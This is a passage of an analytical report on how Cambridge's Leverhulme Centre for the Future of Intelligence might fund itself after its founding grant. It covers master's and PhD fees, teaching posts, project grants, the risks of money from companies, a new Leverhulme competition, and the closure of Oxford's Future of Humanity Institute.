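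CFI doesn't publish its spending by programme, so outsiders can't tell what share of its effort goes to safety, though safety is clearly a minority of the subjects it covers. The Institute for Technology and Humanity describes CFI's purpose as making AI "broadly beneficial", which is broad enough to include research on random forests and Chinese funeral customs. That breadth makes the centre harder to describe to a funder interested in only one of those subjects, but it also lets CFI apply to more kinds of funder.

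## Paying for the centre after the founding grant

When Cambridge announced the founding grant in 2015, Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the founders would "aim to build longer-lasting funding on top of this". Eleven years later CFI has several other ways of raising money, and teaching is probably the most dependable. Core funding, which pays for a centre's general running and for research that no outside funder has asked for, is harder to replace. The founding grant provided up to £1 million of it a year.

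### Student fees

CFI's first degree, the MSt in AI Ethics and Society, began in October 2021. Varsity, the Cambridge student newspaper, covered the launch in *University launches UK’s first Master’s degree in responsible use of artificial intelligence*. The course is for people with jobs, who come to Cambridge for four separate weeks and do most of the rest online. CFI teaches it with the University's adult education arm, now called Professional and Continuing Education. According to the University of Cambridge's *Ethical and social thinking for the age of AI*, the group starting in September 2027 will have about 65 students, and the course gets about four applications for every place.

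For students who started the MSt in 2025, the University of Cambridge charged £24,894 for the whole course, or £37,332 if they came from overseas. At those rates, a class of 65 would pay about £1.6 million if all were British and £2.4 million if all were from overseas, before any bursaries. If CFI fills a class of that size every year, the MSt alone will bring in more per year than the founding grant did.

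CFI doesn't keep all of that money. Most Cambridge postgraduates pay a single fee for tuition and college membership, according to the University's *Fees and funding*, and every MSt student joins a college. Professional and Continuing Education presumably takes a share too, as does the University for buildings and administration. The split does not appear to be public, so CFI could be making a comfortable surplus on the course or barely covering its costs.

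Teaching costs are considerable. Each MSt student writes a 15,000-word dissertation and has five meetings with a supervisor, which comes to 325 meetings for a full class, in addition to lectures and marking. The founding grant paid for research, but fees have to cover teaching first, so a pound of fees supports much less research than a pound of the grant did.

CFI's other master's course, the MPhil in Ethics of AI, Data and Algorithms, is full-time and lasts nine months. Students take one core module and at least four electives, and write two essays and a dissertation under individual supervision. Postgraduate Search's *MPhil in Ethics of AI, Data and Algorithms*, an entry on a commercial listings site, gives a fee of £20,589 for British students starting in October 2026, but this is only a rough guide to the official fee. CFI does not seem to publish the class size, so any estimate of the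 course's income would be a guess.

On the Centre's *MPhil in Ethics of AI, Data & Algorithms* website, a student from 2023–24 credits the course with helping him get a full-time job at the AI Safety Institute. That is a good selling point, but demand for such courses could still fall if other universities offer cheaper ones or employers lose interest in AI ethics as a qualification.

In September 2026, the University of Cambridge opened applications for a PhD in AI and Society, which CFI had been planning in 2023, for students starting in October 2027. The PhD will probably help CFI's reputation more than its budget, since doctoral students need years of individual supervision and many need scholarships.

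### Posts for teachers

In early 2023 the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence told job applicants that its staff had gone on to tenure and other posts at Toronto, Glasgow, the London School of Economics and Oxford. That is a good record for the researchers, but it also suggests that the centre had few secure jobs to offer them.

CFI has since created at least two posts that look more secure. It advertised an *Assistant Professorship in AI and Ethical Design* and an *Assistant Professorship in Social Science of AI*, both starting on 1 September 2025. The assistant professor in ethical design would teach, mark and supervise on both master's courses, help to choose the students, and contribute to new courses such as the PhD. Caviola, who leads Cambridge Digital Minds, is now an assistant professor in social science and CFI's director of admissions.

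In October 2025 the Institute for Technology and Humanity announced six new faculty members across CFI, CSER and CHIA, all of whom would teach that academic year. The two who went to CHIA were Ariel Goldstein, who studies unconscious thought, and Umang Bhatt, who works on trustworthy AI.

CFI and ITH have not said publicly whether these posts are permanent, but the two CFI posts probably are. The design advert has no end date, whereas CFI stated the term when it advertised for an associate teaching professor in 2023 and for a one-year executive director in 2025. Cambridge also normally keeps its assistant professors on after probation.

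It is also unclear who pays for these posts. The most likely source is the University's general budget, supported by student fees, because the posts involve so much teaching, though the founding grant could have covered the first year. CFI also wanted a candidate who could raise outside money for research, so even someone with a secure salary may have to find the money for assistants, travel and experiments.

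Some of CFI's best-known researchers probably have less secure jobs. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's People page lists Nowaczyk-Basińska, Hollanek and Eleanor Drage, who co-directs a programme, as assistant research professors. Universities usually fund research posts from grants, and the posts often end when the grants do.

### Project grants

CFI does not appear to publish a full list of its current grants with their sums and end dates, so outsiders can't work out how much of its research is funded beyond 2026. The University of Cambridge's *Currently Active Grants in AHSS* lists only a sample of grants in the arts, humanities and social sciences. Its entry for Charlotte Hammer of CSER, for example, gives her funder and subject but no sum or end date.

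CFI's known project funders include Schmidt Sciences, which supports Nowaczyk-Basińska's work on digital immortality. In 2023 CFI was hiring for a two-year OECD project, which should have finished by now unless it was extended.

Project grants suit research that a funder already wants. They are much less useful for keeping a philosopher, a computer scientist and a historian in the same building so that they might develop ideas together, which was a large part of the reason for the founding grant. A centre that depends on project grants also has to keep applying for them, and the people best able to write the applications often have the most teaching to do.

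### Gifts, and the problem with company money

The University of Cambridge is asking philanthropists and companies to support CFI if they "share our mission to advance AI as a force for good". People can give by card or direct debit, and larger donors can speak to the fundraiser for the arts and humanities. The appeal has no target and lists no existing donors, so it does not show whether CFI is receiving gifts.

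CHIA has had more visible success. In December 2023, a few weeks after ITH opened, Varsity reported that Google had become CHIA's first funding partner, with an unrestricted grant and support for a postdoctoral fellowship. The article doesn't give the sum. Zoubin Ghahramani, who led the collaboration, was a Cambridge professor and a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind. He had also been CFI's first deputy director, so CFI's founders had good industry connections if the centre wanted a similar arrangement.

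An unrestricted grant is better for academic independence than a contract for a particular study, because the company doesn't choose the project. But the researchers still know who paid and that the company might not pay again. There is no public evidence that Google has influenced CHIA's findings. It would be harder to detect whether researchers had decided against writing a paper because it might annoy a sponsor.

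The problem would be worse for CFI, since judging AI companies is a larger part of its work. Its researchers helped develop a method for predicting where companies' models will fail. Ó hÉigeartaigh has argued that many of the people who warn about a race with China stand to gain from the warning, and his critics could make a similar argument about him if an American AI company funded his programme. The Leverhulme Trust was a convenient funder in this respect, because about half its investments were in Unilever, a consumer goods company.

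Refusing all company money would also have a drawback, because AI companies have the models, the computing power and many of the technical staff that CFI's researchers need. Some of the evaluation work already involved Microsoft researchers. A sensible compromise would be for CFI to publish the size and terms of every company gift, and not use any gift to fund research that assesses the donor's products. CFI does not seem to have published such a policy.

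### Could the Leverhulme Trust pay again?

The Trust certainly has the money. In July 2025 it marked its hundredth anniversary by promising £100 million for British research on top of its usual £120 million or so a year. Times Higher Education's *£100 million investment ‘shows confidence’ in blue-sky research* (2025) gives the breakdown:

| Use | Amount | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Research centres | £50 million | Five new centres, up to £10 million each |
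| Doctoral training | £20 million | At least 200 students |
| Research leadership awards | £20 million | Up to £1 million for each researcher |
| Equity, diversity and inclusion partnerships | £10 million | Funding, networks and mentoring for underrepresented groups |

The Leverhulme Trust (2025) plans to provide this support over three years. The maximum grant for a centre is the same as in 2015, so inflation has made it worth much less. The Trust still expects each new centre to support 40 to 50 academics.

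The competition's timing is bad for CFI. It opens in February 2027, and outline proposals are due that June, according to the University of Glasgow's *Leverhulme Centenary Research Centres 2027*. If the founding grant ended in October 2026, CFI would have gone eight months without it by the time outlines were due, and a winning centre would be unlikely to open before 2028.

The Trust's rule against duplicating the work of existing centres may also be a problem. Bournemouth University told its staff that in the 2024 round the rule covered both university centres and those funded by UKRI, the government's research funding body. Read strictly, this excludes CFI, which is a university centre and would be asking for money to carry on. But the rule could also be read as meant only to avoid paying for the same thing twice, in which case CFI continuing its own work would not count as duplication.

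The generous reading is reasonable, but it doesn't help CFI much. According to the Cambridge Centre for Data-Driven Discovery notice, the scheme is meant to encourage approaches that may "establish or reshape a field of study". CFI could claim to do that in 2015, when few universities had anything like it. It would now need a new idea, and the Trust chose another centre on human life and AI as recently as March 2025. CFI's researchers would probably do better to propose a new centre on a narrower question than to ask for ten more years of the present one.

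They would also have to persuade Cambridge to put their bid forward. Glasgow and the University of Bath may each lead only one bid, and Cambridge had the same limit in 2015. The centre, which has already received £10 million, would be competing within Cambridge against bids from any other subject the Trust is willing to fund.

Winning a centre grant also costs a university money. The University of Glasgow's *Leverhulme Research Centres Briefing* (2026) warns departments that the Trust pays for only a limited amount of academics' time, so the university has to contribute much of the director's time for ten years. Glasgow wrote the briefing in August, before the Trust had published its guidance for 2027, and based it on earlier rounds. The new rules could be more favourable to existing centres, or could exclude them.

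CFI's staff can still apply for the Trust's smaller awards. A research leadership award of up to £1 million would match what the founding grant provided in a good year, but it would support one person's programme and could not sustain the whole centre.

### No announced successor

By early December 2026 there was no public sign of a successor to the founding grant, and neither CFI nor the University seems to have published a financial plan for the years after it. Nobody has announced a new name for the centre either. The University's MPhil page leaves out "Leverhulme" in a couple of places, but its PhD page includes it, so the omission looks like shorthand.

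CFI's teaching calendar is the best evidence that the centre will continue. The University is taking applications for an MSt whose last teaching week in Cambridge is in September 2028. It is also launching a PhD at the centre, and a student who starts in October 2027 will need a supervisor until at least 2030. The University would be unlikely to launch a PhD there if it expected the centre to close within months.

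These are commitments to students, however, and the University could honour them with a much smaller CFI or move the courses to another part of ITH. A gradual change is more likely than a sudden closure. The teachers would stay, and some researchers would leave as their grants ran out. CFI would then look more like an ordinary university department, and its size would depend largely on how many students it attracted.

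### The Oxford institute that closed

The University of Oxford closed Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute on 16 April 2024, after just over 18 years. Bostrom had led CFI's original Oxford spoke, and the Leverhulme Trust was also one of his institute's larger funders.

The Future of Humanity Institute seems to have closed for reasons other than a lack of donors. In 2018 Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, recommended grants to it of up to about £13.4 million over three years, much of it conditional on hiring. The maximum was more than four times what CFI's founding grant paid per year. The institute blamed its closure on "increasing administrative headwinds" within Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, to which it belonged. That is one side's account of a dispute, but it shows that a research centre can have rich supporters and still lose the backing of the university department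 above it.

CFI has some of the same weaknesses. It is also a small interdisciplinary group on the humanities side of an old university, and many of its researchers have depended on outside money. It was also linked to a philosophy faculty through its MSt, which Cambridge still listed under the Faculty of Philosophy in 2025. The faculty's degree committee was responsible for the course's academic standards. Cambridge now lists all three of CFI's degrees under ITH.

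That move is one reason to think CFI is safer than Bostrom's institute was. CFI belongs to an institute that exists to house centres like it, and its academic director helps to run that institute. The Oxford institute was mainly a research group, whereas CFI also teaches degrees that bring in fees, so closing it would save Cambridge money but also lose it income. There is no published sign of a quarrel between CFI and the University.

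This protection is limited, because ITH is part of the School of Arts and Humanities and probably has less independence than a department. If the School decided it could no longer afford three centres, CFI's supporters at the institute could argue its case but might not have the final decision.
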